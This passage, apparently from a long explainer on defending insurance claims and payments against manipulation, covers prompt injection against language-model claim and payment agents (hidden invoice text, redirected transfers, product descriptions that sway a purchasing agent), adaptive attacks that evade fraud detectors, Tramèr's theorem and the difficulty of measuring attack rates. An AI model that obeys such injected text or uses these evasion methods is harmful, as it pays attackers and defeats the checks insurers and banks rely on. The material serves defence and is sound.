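| Fixed rules outside the model | Payments to unknown accounts or above the policy limit | Payments to a dishonest approved garage | New payees wait for checks | Moderate, to maintain rules and payee lists |
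| Separate reader and payer | Injected text reaching the part that pays | False values in permitted fields | Unusual documents wait | Moderate, to build the system and handle unusual documents |
| Human approval above a sum | Large payments without a person's consent | Claims just below the sum, or careless approval | Minutes to days | High if the sum is low |

Read-only access would not have stopped the attack on bunq's assistant, because the assistant only had to display a message. It also does not prevent the kind of data leak that *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) examines with a banking agent. The firm therefore has to restrict which files the model can open as well as which payments it can make.

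A cap on each payment needs a second cap on the total. With a limit of €500 per payment, an attacker could still take €50,000 in 100 payments. Zscaler suspects that the owner of the malicious website chose payments worth $1 to $5 to stay within agents' usual spending limits.

A list of approved payees works well against redirected payments. In the *AutoDojo* example, the injected text was meant to send the money to the attacker's account. A bank that let the agent pay only known accounts would have blocked the transfer even without a filter. The list does not protect against a dishonest party who is already on it.

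A valid digital signature doesn't guarantee that an AI agent bought what the customer wanted. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a signed mandate records what the agent has authority to buy. But *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) shows that prompt injection can influence the agent before it signs, for example through a product description that changes how the agent ranks the options. Mastercard is adding a record of the buyer's intention to the payment, which could at least help settle who is liable afterwards.

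An insurer can separate reading from paying by letting the language model fill in only a few fields, such as the amount, the date and the garage's registration number. Ordinary code checks these values against the policy and takes the bank account from the insurer's own records. The words "drive safely" would have no field to go into. The garage could still try to make the model report €940 instead of €640, so the code should also compare the amount with the invoice's itemised costs. This design suits repair bills better than injury claims, because much of the evidence for an injury claim is narrative that doesn't fit into fields.

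Project Nemo gives a rough idea of how much human approval slows a claim. Its agents finish in less than five minutes, but processing still takes between a few hours and a day, down from several days before. Much of the remaining time is probably spent waiting for an employee to approve the claim.

The staff cost depends on the sum above which the firm requires an employee's approval. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and each approval takes five minutes. If 120 claims exceed €2,000, approving them takes 10 hours a day. If the insurer lowers the sum to €500 and 600 claims exceed it, approvals take 50 hours a day, or almost seven full-time employees. With the lower sum, fraudsters who keep their claims just below it get less from each claim.

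The insurer also has to choose which decisions people check. Allianz says in its account of Nemo that it never automates payout decisions, but elsewhere it mentions only that possible rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Reviewing rejections protects honest customers, but a fraudster wants an approval, so human review can stop the fraud only if it covers approvals.

Even that review may fail if the employee sees only a summary written by the manipulated model. Opening the original invoice takes longer but could reveal the garage's note. The employee also needs to see the text the software extracted, because a PDF can contain words that are invisible on the page.

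## How do attack detectors work, and why do adaptive attackers get past them?

A firm that runs an attack detector scores every record twice, once for fraud and once for signs that someone has tuned the record to get a low fraud score. If the detector's score is too high, the firm holds the transfer even if the fraud model would pass it. Prompt-injection filters and image forensics check for manipulation in text and pictures.

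An invented bank transfer can illustrate the main kinds of detector. A thief has taken over a customer's account and wants to send €2,400 to a new payee at 3 a.m. The bank's fraud model would score this transfer at 0.91, and the bank blocks anything above 0.50. After experimenting with a substitute for the bank's model, the thief instead sends €780 at 6 p.m. on a Friday. This transfer scores 0.47, so the bank lets it through.

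### Six kinds of detector

The most direct method is to train a second model to detect attacks. The bank runs attack software on past fraudulent transfers to produce versions that its fraud model accepts, then trains the second model to tell these from ordinary transfers. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a similar workflow and reports that the second model can learn subtle differences that simple statistics miss. For example, it might learn that altered transfers tend to score just below 0.50. This works only if real thieves use methods like those in the bank's attack software. A thief who keeps altering a transfer until its score falls to 0.30 may leave no such sign.

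Other detectors measure how far a record is from normal data, on the assumption that attacks fall where honest records are rare. The bank compares the €780 transfer with the most similar past transfers and holds it if none is close. Clipping extreme values relies on the same assumption, and it didn't help when Zeng and colleagues tried it.

The bank can also measure this distance inside a tree model, using the method from *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022). Each tree sends a record to one of its leaves, the end points that hold the tree's predictions. The detector lists the leaves a new record reaches and finds the training record with the same predicted class and the most similar list. The score is the number of trees in which the two records reach different leaves. In a model with 100 trees, an ordinary €780 transfer might share 95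 leaves with a past transfer, for a score of 5. A tuned transfer might reach a combination of leaves unlike any in the training data and score 30.

Devos and colleagues tested this method on eight datasets, none of them claims or payments, and it did best overall. Two standard anomaly detectors applied to the records themselves mostly did poorly, except on some of the largest alterations. But none of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors. An attacker with a copy of the trees could search for a record that scores low and reaches a familiar combination of leaves.

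A third approach uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. If the bank trains it only on legitimate transfers, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) uses one that reduces ten payment features to four numbers, and passes the rebuilding error to a gradient-boosted fraud model as one extra input. For the thief's original plan, a transfer of €2,400 at 3 a.m., the autoencoder might return €1,500 at 11 p.m., which is a large error. If the thief tunes the transfer to €780 at 6 p.m., it might return €765 at 5:40 p.m., so the transfer would stand out less.

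Detectors based on model uncertainty assume that attackers change as little as possible and so stop close to the decision boundary. A simple measure of uncertainty is $1-|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the fraud score. It gives 0.94 for the thief's transfer and 0.10 for a transfer with a fraud score of 0.05. In Devos and colleagues' tests, it worked well against the smallest successful alterations. On one dataset, it averaged 0.68 for those alterations and 0.017 for normal records, but only 0.008 for larger alterations, so the model was more certain about the larger attacks than about normal records. *USAD* (2026), a newer detector that uses uncertainty, caught 99.8% of the examples from one standard attack but only 63.4% of those from another of the same size.

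The bank can also make small, harmless changes to the input and see whether the output changes. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compares a model's predictions for a photograph, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy. For the €780 transfer, the bank might recompute the score at €770 and €790. A jump from 0.47 to 0.60 would suggest that someone had chosen an amount just on the safe side of a boundary. But a tree model's score changes in jumps, so an honest customer who happens to send €780 would trigger the same alarm. There are also fewer harmless changes the bank can make to a payment than to a photograph, since changing the payee makes it a different payment.

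Finally, the bank can run two different models and hold any transfer on which they disagree. This assumes that a record tuned to fool one model won't fool the other. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) measured how well attacks on Lending Club loans carry over between models. Attacks computed on a neural network called RLN cut XGBoost's accuracy from 67.9% to 11.8% and a random forest's from 64.6% to 7.8%. Comparing XGBoost with the random forest would have revealed few of the attacks, because both were usually wrong. The accuracy of another neural network, STG, fell only from 66.0% to 63.7%, so STG must have disagreed with XGBoost on at least 52% of the altered loans.

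STG therefore looks useful as a second check, but the bank would need to know how often the two models disagree about honest borrowers. Their accuracies on unaltered loans are consistent with any disagreement rate from 2% to 66%. The results also don't cover an attacker who tunes a loan application to fool both models at once.

### Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten detectors

In 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying manipulated images correctly and were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and got past all of them. Three used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis (which re-expresses an image as a sum of standard patterns), two compared statistical distributions, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the network.

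Their main idea was to attack the classifier and the detector together. In the terms of the bank example, let $h(x)$ and $f(x)$ be the fraud model's raw scores for "honest" and "fraud", and let $D(x)$ be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags the record. The attacker defines a third class, "manipulated", with the score

$$m(x)=(D(x)+1)\cdot\max\big(h(x),f(x)\big)$$

If the larger of $h$ and $f$ is positive, "manipulated" has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the record. The attacker then treats the three scores as one model and looks for an altered record $x'$ that minimises

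$$\|x'-x\|^2+c\cdot\max\big(\max(f(x'),m(x'))-h(x'),\,0\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls to zero when "honest" scores at least as high as the other two classes. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. Suppose $h=2$, $f=1$ and $D=0.5$. Then $m=3$, and the detector catches the record. If the attacker can lower $D$ to −0.2 without changing $h$ or $f$, $m$ falls to 1.6 and the record passes both checks.

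The table shows four of the results on images of handwritten digits. The middle column gives the share of attacks each defence stopped when the attacker ignored it. The last column shows how much larger the average change to the image had to be when the attacker took the defence into account.

| Defence | Attacks stopped when the attacker ignored it | Extra change needed to beat it |
|---|---:|---:|
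| Extra "manipulated" class in the classifier | 98.5% | 10% |
| Separate detection network | 98% | 13% |
| Uncertainty when parts of the network are randomly switched off | 75% | 80% |
| Blurring the image first | 80% | 0% |

Keeping the defence secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, built a copy of the first defence in the table from one half, and used it to attack a version trained on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed against an undefended model.

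The randomised detector was the hardest to defeat. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, as it still caught 60% of the altered images. That test alone would have made the detector look fairly robust. They then changed the attack's objective so that each altered image had to fool several randomly reduced versions of the network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On small colour photographs, the detector forced attackers to make changes five times larger, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

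They also found that some supposed signs of manipulation were peculiar to the dataset. One detector looked for unusual values in the last principal components of images of digits. Those components mostly describe the border of the image, which is almost always black in that dataset, and the attack software had put faint grey pixels there. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, and an attacker could remove it from the digits by leaving the border unchanged.

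A payments firm could make the same mistake. If its attack software produces amounts such as €779.9837, a second classifier may reach perfect accuracy by looking for more than two decimal places. It would catch no real thieves, because they have to enter amounts in euros and cents.

### Successful attacks that look normal

A fraud model gives low scores to records that resemble honest ones, so a thief has reason to make a transfer look ordinary. If the thief could copy every field from randomly chosen honest transfers, any rule that flagged 2% of honest transfers would also flag 2% of the thief's. Even a sophisticated anomaly detector would do no better than chance, because nothing in the records would distinguish the two groups. In practice, the thief can't copy every field, because the money must go to an account they can use.

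An altered image can pass as normal even when the attacker hasn't tried to make it look typical. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested estimated how typical an image was of its predicted class. On colour photographs, it rated the altered version as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack on tabular records that exploits this. The attack uses an autoencoder, trained on ordinary records, to compress each record into a few numbers. It alters those numbers instead of the record's fields, then rebuilds the record from them. The rebuilt record tends to have a plausible combination of values, such as an income that fits the occupation. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on a small neural network, using census records (where the model predicts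 income) and German loan applications.

| Data | Attack | Fooled the model | Outliers | Fooled the model and not an outlier |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Census | PGD | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Census | Through the autoencoder | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| German loans | PGD | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% |
| German loans | Through the autoencoder | 9.4% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

On the census data, the new attack fooled the model less often but produced twice as many successful attacks that an outlier test would miss. It worked badly on the loan data, where the autoencoder was trained on only 1,000 records and reconstructed about a quarter of the categorical values incorrectly. Ordinary PGD did far better on the loans, and most of its altered applications passed the outlier test, although PGD does not try to evade it.

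The outlier test may be too lenient. It depends on the same autoencoder, which learned the loan data poorly. The published formula also compares a distance with a cut-off meant for its square, which for the loan data would make the cut-off 15.5 instead of 3.9. If the researchers' code does the same, the real outlier rates are higher than reported. The autoencoder attack also rebuilds the whole record, including fields an applicant can't change. The results still undermine the idea that an altered record must look strange, but they don't show how often a real applicant could submit one that looks normal.

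### Adaptive tests since 2017

Some newer evaluations still don't use adaptive attacks. TriScore combines three of the signals described above: how unusual the model's raw outputs are, how close the prediction is to a boundary, and how stable it is when the image changes slightly. Gursoy and Mansard compared it with 15 other detectors on four image models, and it had the best average ranking score on all four. But none of the attacks was designed to evade TriScore, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would detect adaptive attacks. Combining signals gives an attacker more conditions to satisfy, but the attacker could try to meet them all in a single optimisation.

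In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used four older detectors' own scores to attack them. The detectors relied on the classifier's confidence, energy (a related measure), distance from normal data, and patterns of activity inside the network. The detectors let through between 97% and 100% of successful attacks.

The researchers then trained a detector on adaptive attacks. The detector uses a second model, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. At each training step, they create images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier, then train the verifier to label those images correctly. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's answer.

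The adaptive training helped a great deal. Attackers who could change every pixel by a small fixed amount got 51% to 57% of their successful attacks past the verifier. In a test on one dataset, leaving out this training raised the figure from 54% to almost 100%. But a different attack limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, and about 95% or more of these attempts got through on two of the three datasets, with 38% on the third. A bank that trained a verifier on small changes to every field might be similarly unprepared for a thief who makes one large change to the transaction amount.

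Even the better result would be hard to use in payments. The verifier wrongly rejected slightly more than 5% of unaltered images. With the same error rates, a bank would hold over 500 of every 10,000 honest transfers and miss more than half of the tuned attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the verifier caught 22% to 29% of the attacks it handled best.

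An adaptive test should measure how often the whole system fails. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) separates three figures that reports often mix up. Suppose an attacker alters 100 fraudulent transactions, the fraud model passes 80, and the detector misses 20 of those 80. The attack's success rate against the fraud model is 80%, its rate of evading the detector among those successes is 25%, and its joint success rate is 20%. The bank loses money only on the 20 transactions that pass both checks. Unless a report gives all three figures, a weak attack on the fraud model can make the detector look good.

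The test must also use an attack capable of exposing the detector's weaknesses. Some detectors contain steps that block gradients, such as converting a score to a rank, which stops attacks that need gradients without making the system any safer. *A Few Large Shifts* replaces such steps with smooth approximations during the attack. Tree models block gradients altogether, so a bank that uses them should test with a search that needs only scores or decisions, or with a substitute neural network. The bank should also let the testers see the detector's design and revise their method after a failure, as Carlini and Wagner did with the randomised detector.

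### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows mathematically that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier. Researchers have made slow progress on robust classification, so claims of a successful detector deserve suspicion, even though repeated failures can't prove that the next one will fail.

The theorem treats the detector and the model it protects as one system, which either labels an input or rejects it. Let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between a record $x$ and an altered record $x'$. The system is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. A classifier cannot reject inputs, so it is robust on $x$ at a given distance only if it correctly labels every record within that distance of $x$.

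Tramèr proved that if a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on some share of records, there is a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on at least the same share. Given a possibly altered record $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the record, use its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any record $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and use the label of $x'$.
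3. If there is no such record, guess.

To see why this works, take a record $x$ on which the detector is robust, and suppose an attacker has moved it by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects it, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different record $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality (a direct route is never longer than a detour) gives

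$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within the range where the detector never accepts a record with the wrong label. The classifier is therefore right whenever the detector is robust on the original record, which proves the theorem.

For example, suppose distance is the difference in amount and $\epsilon$ is €200. A thief lowers the amount of a fraudulent transaction from €900 to €820, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches amounts from €720 to €920 and finds €905, which the detector accepts and labels as fraud. Because €905 is within €200 of the original €900, the label must be correct.

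The method comes from error-correcting codes, where a receiver repairs a garbled message by choosing the nearest valid one. For images, the search in step 2 is far too slow to use because it must try every combination of small changes to thousands of pixels. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem mainly to check whether a detector's published results are plausible.

### Checking 14 published detectors

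Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors. Where robust accuracy wasn't reported, he estimated it as 100% minus the classifier's ordinary error rate, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks the detector missed. This tends to understate the robust accuracy a paper claims, because it can count the same image twice. He then compared each detector's robust accuracy with that of the best known classifier at half the distance.

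One detector for small colour photographs had error rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, which implied that a classifier could reach a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half the distance. The best existing classifier reached 10% at that distance. For another detector, the implied accuracy was 75% and the best classifier reached 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Researchers had already broken several of these detectors with stronger attacks.

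Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. Some tried adaptive attacks, but these were probably weak. One paper reported good results on handwritten digits for changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no detector could recognise the result as manipulated.

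This check doesn't strictly prove that the 12 claims were wrong, because the implied classifiers need enormous computing power, and that much power might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely, because a lack of data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

Detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees provide some support for the theorem's factor of two, and their results can't be due to weak testing. A detector with such a guarantee had a robust accuracy of 37% at one distance, and a classifier with one had 39% at half that distance. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%.

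### What the theorem means for claims and payments

The theorem still allows detection, and a system that can reject inputs may cope with changes twice as large as one that must always answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that provably catches every successful attack up to a stated size. It uses a network whose output can't change faster than a known rate, so a small attack can push an image only slightly past the boundary between two classes. The detector catches these images by rejecting everything close to a boundary.

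These detectors raise false alarms because many unaltered images also lie near a boundary. The guaranteed detector rejected 10.5% of unaltered images at an attack size of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1.0. On an ordinary network, a version with only a partial guarantee rejected 93.6% at 0.5. Adversarial training moved images away from the boundaries and cut this to 32.2%. A bank would soon lose customers if it held a third of its honest payments, but an insurer that already sends a third of its claims to a handler might accept that rate.

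A defender may also do better by waiting to classify inputs in batches. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction, which means adapting the model to the batch of inputs it has to classify. The paper cites a proof that, for some problems, this combination gives guarantees that are otherwise impossible. An insurer that settles claims overnight could work in batches, but a card network has to answer within a fraction of a second.

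Tramèr's proof also assumes that distance is the same in both directions, which is often false when distance measures how hard a change is for the attacker. A thief who lowers a transfer from €900 to €700 gives up €200, but loses nothing by raising one from €700 to €900. A claim can be delayed but not moved back in time. A driver with an old dent can wait from day 10 of a policy until day 100 to report it, but on day 100 can no longer report it as of day 10.

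The proof fails in the driver's case. Given the claim made on day 100, the classifier might search the claims that the driver could still make at low cost, but these all have later dates, so it would miss the original. It might instead search the claims that could have turned into this one. That search includes day 10 but also day 5, which a driver on day 10 could no longer choose, so the detector's guarantee need not cover it. A robust detector might therefore exist for such attacks without implying an equally robust classifier, though this argument does not give insurers a way to build such a detector.

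The theorem also implies little about attacks that change only one field. If distance is the number of fields changed, a detector robust to two changes implies a classifier robust to one, but a detector robust to one change implies only a classifier that is correct on unaltered records. A single change can be enough for an attacker, as in the Sony researchers' German loan experiment.

Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects a record if the classifier gives a different label to any other record within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose an altered record $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of the original gets the wrong label and the detector accepts it. A record halfway between the two is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so it must have the same wrong label. But it is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the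 original, which contradicts the assumption that the classifier is robust at that distance.

Tramèr states this for any distance, but some pairs of records have no halfway point, such as two that differ only in using Visa or Mastercard. If changing the card type counts as a distance of 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1, the detector searches within a distance of 0.5, finds no other record and never rejects anything. A firm therefore can't assume that a robust classifier for categorical fields will give it a robust detector.

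Records are easier to test exhaustively than images because an attacker has fewer possible versions to choose from. A thief who can choose from 40 amounts, 48 half-hour slots, three devices and ten receiving accounts has 57,600 possible versions of a transfer. A bank could score all of them in a test and find every version that gets past both the fraud model and the detector. It could also run Tramèr's classifier, which requires a search that is infeasible for an image but would cover at most 57,600 records here.

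The most useful step is to add evidence that the attacker can't alter. For example, the bank could confirm the device through a separate channel and get the age and history of the receiving account from the other bank. If changing the device or account then no longer helps the thief, he can usefully vary only the amount and the time, which cuts the number of versions from 57,600 to 1,920. Tramèr's theorem still applies if the bank treats records that differ in a fixed field as infinitely far apart, but detection and classification both become easier because fewer attacks remain.

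Such evidence also helps detect attacks that look normal. The thief can copy the amount and timing of an honest payment but can't give a week-old account five years of ordinary use. But the bank has to be sure that the thief can't fake or obtain the evidence. Malware on the customer's phone could approve the device check, and a criminal who buys someone else's long-established account also gets its history.

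## Why is it hard to know how often attacks happen and whether a detector works?

To judge an attack detector, a firm needs to know how many attacks took place, including those the detector missed, but it rarely does. Attacks probably make up a tiny share of claims and transactions, and the firm learns the truth about many cases late or not at all.

### How rarity affects precision

Suppose a payment firm handles 1,000,000 transactions, 100 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other transactions. The firm gets 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. Investigators would have to check about 112 flagged transactions, on average, for each attack they found.

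In general, if $\pi$ is the share of transactions that are attacks, $r$ is the share of attacks the detector catches and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

For a precision of 50%, half the detector's alarms must be correct, so with 90 true alarms it could wrongly flag at most 90 of the other 999,900 transactions. That is a false positive rate of about 0.009%. The table gives the precision of a detector that catches 90% of attacks.

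| Attacks per million | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 10,000 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |

If attacks become ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. This problem doesn't show up in many research datasets because half their records are attacks. On such a dataset, even the detector with a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 98.9%.

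Estimates of the base rate vary widely even for ordinary fraud. Malinga (2026), in *AI helps Discovery Life thwart fraudulent claims*, reports that fraud makes up less than 0.5% of claims at that South African life insurer. SAS (2026), which sells fraud detection software, says about one in ten property and casualty losses includes fraud. If a model caught 90% of fraud and wrongly flagged 1% of honest claims, about 31% of the claims it flagged would be fraudulent at a 0.5% fraud rate, and about 91% at a 10% rate. The two estimates cover different kinds of insurance, and neither source explains how anyone counted the fraud that insurers missed.

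A firm also needs a lot of data to confirm a very low false positive rate. If it tests $n$ honest transactions and gets no false alarms, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Confirming a rate below 0.009% would take about 33,000 honest transactions with no false alarms. The catch rate is also uncertain when the firm has few known attacks to test on. A detector that catches 9 out of 10 attacks might have a true catch rate from about 60% to 98%, while catching 90 out of 100 narrows the range to about 83% to 94%.

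### Late and missing labels

Tax and colleagues say investigators take minutes to days to label a case, while outside reports of fraud take days to weeks. This difference makes a detector look better than it is, because the firm learns about the attacks it caught before it learns about the ones it missed.

Suppose a detector catches 50 out of 100 attacks, and investigators confirm all 50 quickly. After two weeks, cardholders have disputed 10 of the missed payments, so the firm calculates a catch rate of 50 out of 60, or 83%. Once cardholders have disputed 40 of the missed payments, the figure drops to 56%. It never falls to the true 50%, because nobody notices the last ten. The firm could wait for the card issuers' dispute deadline before calculating the rate, but by then attackers may have moved on to other methods.

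Even when a cardholder disputes a payment promptly, the bank gets only part of the information it needs to label an attack. The cardholder can report that the payment was unauthorised, but not that the thief chose €780 to stay below the threshold. The bank may therefore correctly label the payment as fraud but never count it as an attack.

Other labels are missing because of the firm's own decisions. If the firm in the first example automatically blocks all 10,089 flagged transactions, it doesn't find out which were attacks. A manager who counted every block as a success would report a precision of 100% instead of 0.9%. Investigating only the most suspicious cases would also give a misleading figure, because the 200 highest-scoring transactions might include 60 attacks, a precision of 30%, while the other 9,889 include only 30, or 0.3%.

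A new detector can look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it is tested on attacks the old detector caught or on payments the old detector let through. Suppose the old detector caught 50 out of 100 attacks, and the new one would catch 40 of those plus 20 that the old one missed. The new detector's true catch rate is 60%, but it would measure 80% on the attacks the old detector caught and 40% on the attacks among the payments the old detector let through.

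### When customers and fraudsters change

A detector's results can change even if the detector stays the same. Tax and colleagues, writing from experience at Booking.com, say that fraudsters tend to use successful methods more often and blocked ones less often. A test on last year's attacks therefore overstates how well a detector will do against this year's. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old methods to see whether they are still caught, so a firm shouldn't drop old attacks from its tests.

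Changes in how honest customers behave mostly affect the false positive rate. A new checkout page may change how long people take to pay or which fields they fill in. Tax and colleagues warn that such releases can cause a spike in unusual records. If the false positive rate rose from 1% to 3%, the firm in the first example would get almost 30,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

An improvement elsewhere in the system can also make a detector look worse. Suppose 100 attacks reach a payment model, which catches 54 of the 60 crude ones and 12 of the 40 careful ones, or 66% overall. The firm then improves its login checks, which stop 50 of the crude attacks before they reach the model. The model now catches 9 of the remaining 10 crude attacks and the same 12 careful ones. Its catch rate has fallen to 42%, although successful attacks have dropped from 34 to 29.

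### What random reviews can measure

A firm can estimate how much it misses by thoroughly investigating a random sample of cases that nobody suspected. This works well for ordinary insurance fraud. ITWeb's *Veritas thwarts R100m in fraudulent insurance claims* reports that Veritas, a South African fraud detection platform, assessed more than 150,000 claims in 2026 and flagged over 10,000. Investigators found that more than 2,100 of the flagged claims were fraudulent, a precision of roughly 21%.

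ITWeb gives no figure for fraud among the other roughly 140,000 claims. If 0.5% of them were fraudulent, Veritas missed 700 frauds and caught 75% of the total. If 3% were fraudulent, it missed 4,200 and caught a third of the total. A random review of 2,000 unflagged claims would find about ten frauds in the first case and 60 in the second, which is enough to distinguish the two cases.

Random reviews are far less useful for rare attacks. At 100 attacks per million transactions, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no attacks. The firm would need to review about 30,000 transactions to have a 95% chance of including at least one. At 15 minutes each, that is about four years' work for one person. Estimating the attack rate to within about 20% would take roughly 960,000 reviews.

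The firm can save work by reviewing a larger share of the cases where it expects to find attacks. In the first example, the detector misses ten attacks. Suppose eight are among 20,000 transactions that scored just below the detector's threshold, and two are among the remaining 969,911. The firm reviews 5,000 from each group. It should find about two attacks in the first group. Each counts as four, because the firm reviewed a quarter of that group.

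An attack found in the second group would count as 194, because the firm reviewed only one in 194 of those transactions. About 99 times out of 100, the firm would find none, and its estimate would be close to eight. In the remaining case, the estimate would jump to about 200. Tax and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which removing bias almost always makes results less stable. The trade-off is especially difficult with adaptive attackers, because they try to get scores well below the threshold.

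Reviewers also make mistakes. A sample of 30,000 transactions would contain about three attacks. If reviewers mistook 0.1% of the other transactions for attacks, they would report about 30 false ones. They would also miss some real ones, as the loan reviewers described earlier did with forged statements.

A random review of unflagged cases doesn't show how many blocked transactions were legitimate. To estimate that, a firm can use a control group, a random share of transactions that it approves even if they are flagged, and see which ones customers later dispute. Tax and colleagues point out that this is expensive because the firm knowingly lets some fraud through. If 10,089 transactions were flagged, a 1% control group would include about 101 of them, of which only 0.9 on average would be attacks. The firm could lower the cost by approving mainly small payments or those where the model's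 prediction is least certain, but it would then have to correct its estimates because the sample would no longer be purely random.

Planting test attacks is a cheaper way to measure the catch rate, because the firm knows exactly which records it altered. The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones, and it can't show how often real attacks occur.

### What the industry figures count

In November 2026, Zurich UK and the analytics company Quantexa published an analysis attributing about one in five fake claims to AI. According to TechRadar's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud*, organised groups used generative AI to fabricate supporting evidence for these claims. TechRadar does not explain how the analysts determined that a claimant had used AI.

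The figure is a share of detected fraud, so it leaves out every fake claim that Zurich paid. Suppose an insurer catches 100 fake claims and finds AI-made evidence in 20 of them. If it catches half of all other fakes but only 10% of those with AI-made evidence, then about 56% of all fake claims contain AI-made evidence. If it still catches half of the others but 80% of those with AI-made evidence, perhaps because that evidence is crude, the share is about 14%.

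*Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports that Zurich detected 4,359 fraudulent claims worth £109.3 million over the past 12 months, up from the 4,049 claims worth £94.79 million it reported earlier (Zurich, 2025). The £14.5 million increase doesn't necessarily mean there was more fraud, because Zurich had also improved its detection. *Real-Time Claims Fraud Detection* (Celent, 2026) reports that a new system at Zurich UK found £4 million of additional fraud in its first nine weeks. At that pace it would find about £23 million in a year, more than the whole increase. *How Zurich is detecting 20% more claims fraud* (Hughes, 2026) attributes a rise of around 20% in motor and casualty fraud detection to Quantexa's platform.

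The £233 million figure from Aviva (2026) also measures what the insurer detected. Aviva counted more than 18,400 suspect claims in its 2025 data. The total was a record, but also the first to include the Direct Line brands, which Aviva bought that July. Aviva says that a growing number of claims come with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but doesn't say how many.

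People who repeat a fraud total can easily exaggerate how much of it involved AI. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the whole sum, over £230 million, to fraudsters' use of AI tools. Aviva's statement doesn't support this. It describes staged collisions, exaggerated repair costs and inflated injury claims, many of which need no AI.

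The *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) produced with SAS, is based on an opinion survey. ACFE sent the survey to 77,392 members in October 2025 and received 713 usable responses (0.9%). Only 7% of respondents thought their organisation was more than moderately prepared to detect or prevent AI-powered fraud. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, and nobody tested whether the organisations rated as prepared actually were. SAS says that none of the respondents from insurance felt more than moderately confident, but it doesn't say how many insurance respondents there were.

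It is easy to mistake opinions about how common fraud is for measurements. Claims Journal's *Survey* (2024) describes a poll by the automation company Sprout.ai in which 19% of UK claims handlers believed that one in four claims involved digitally faked documents. The poll doesn't show that a quarter of claims involved such documents, or even that most handlers thought so.

Other surveys ask people about their own dishonesty. Admiral, a British insurer, reports that one in eight people admit to exaggerating a claim. In Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026), one in three consumers said they would consider altering an image or document to strengthen a claim. These answers cover behaviour that insurers may never detect, but people who would consider altering evidence may not do it, and some people won't admit to fraud even in an anonymous survey.

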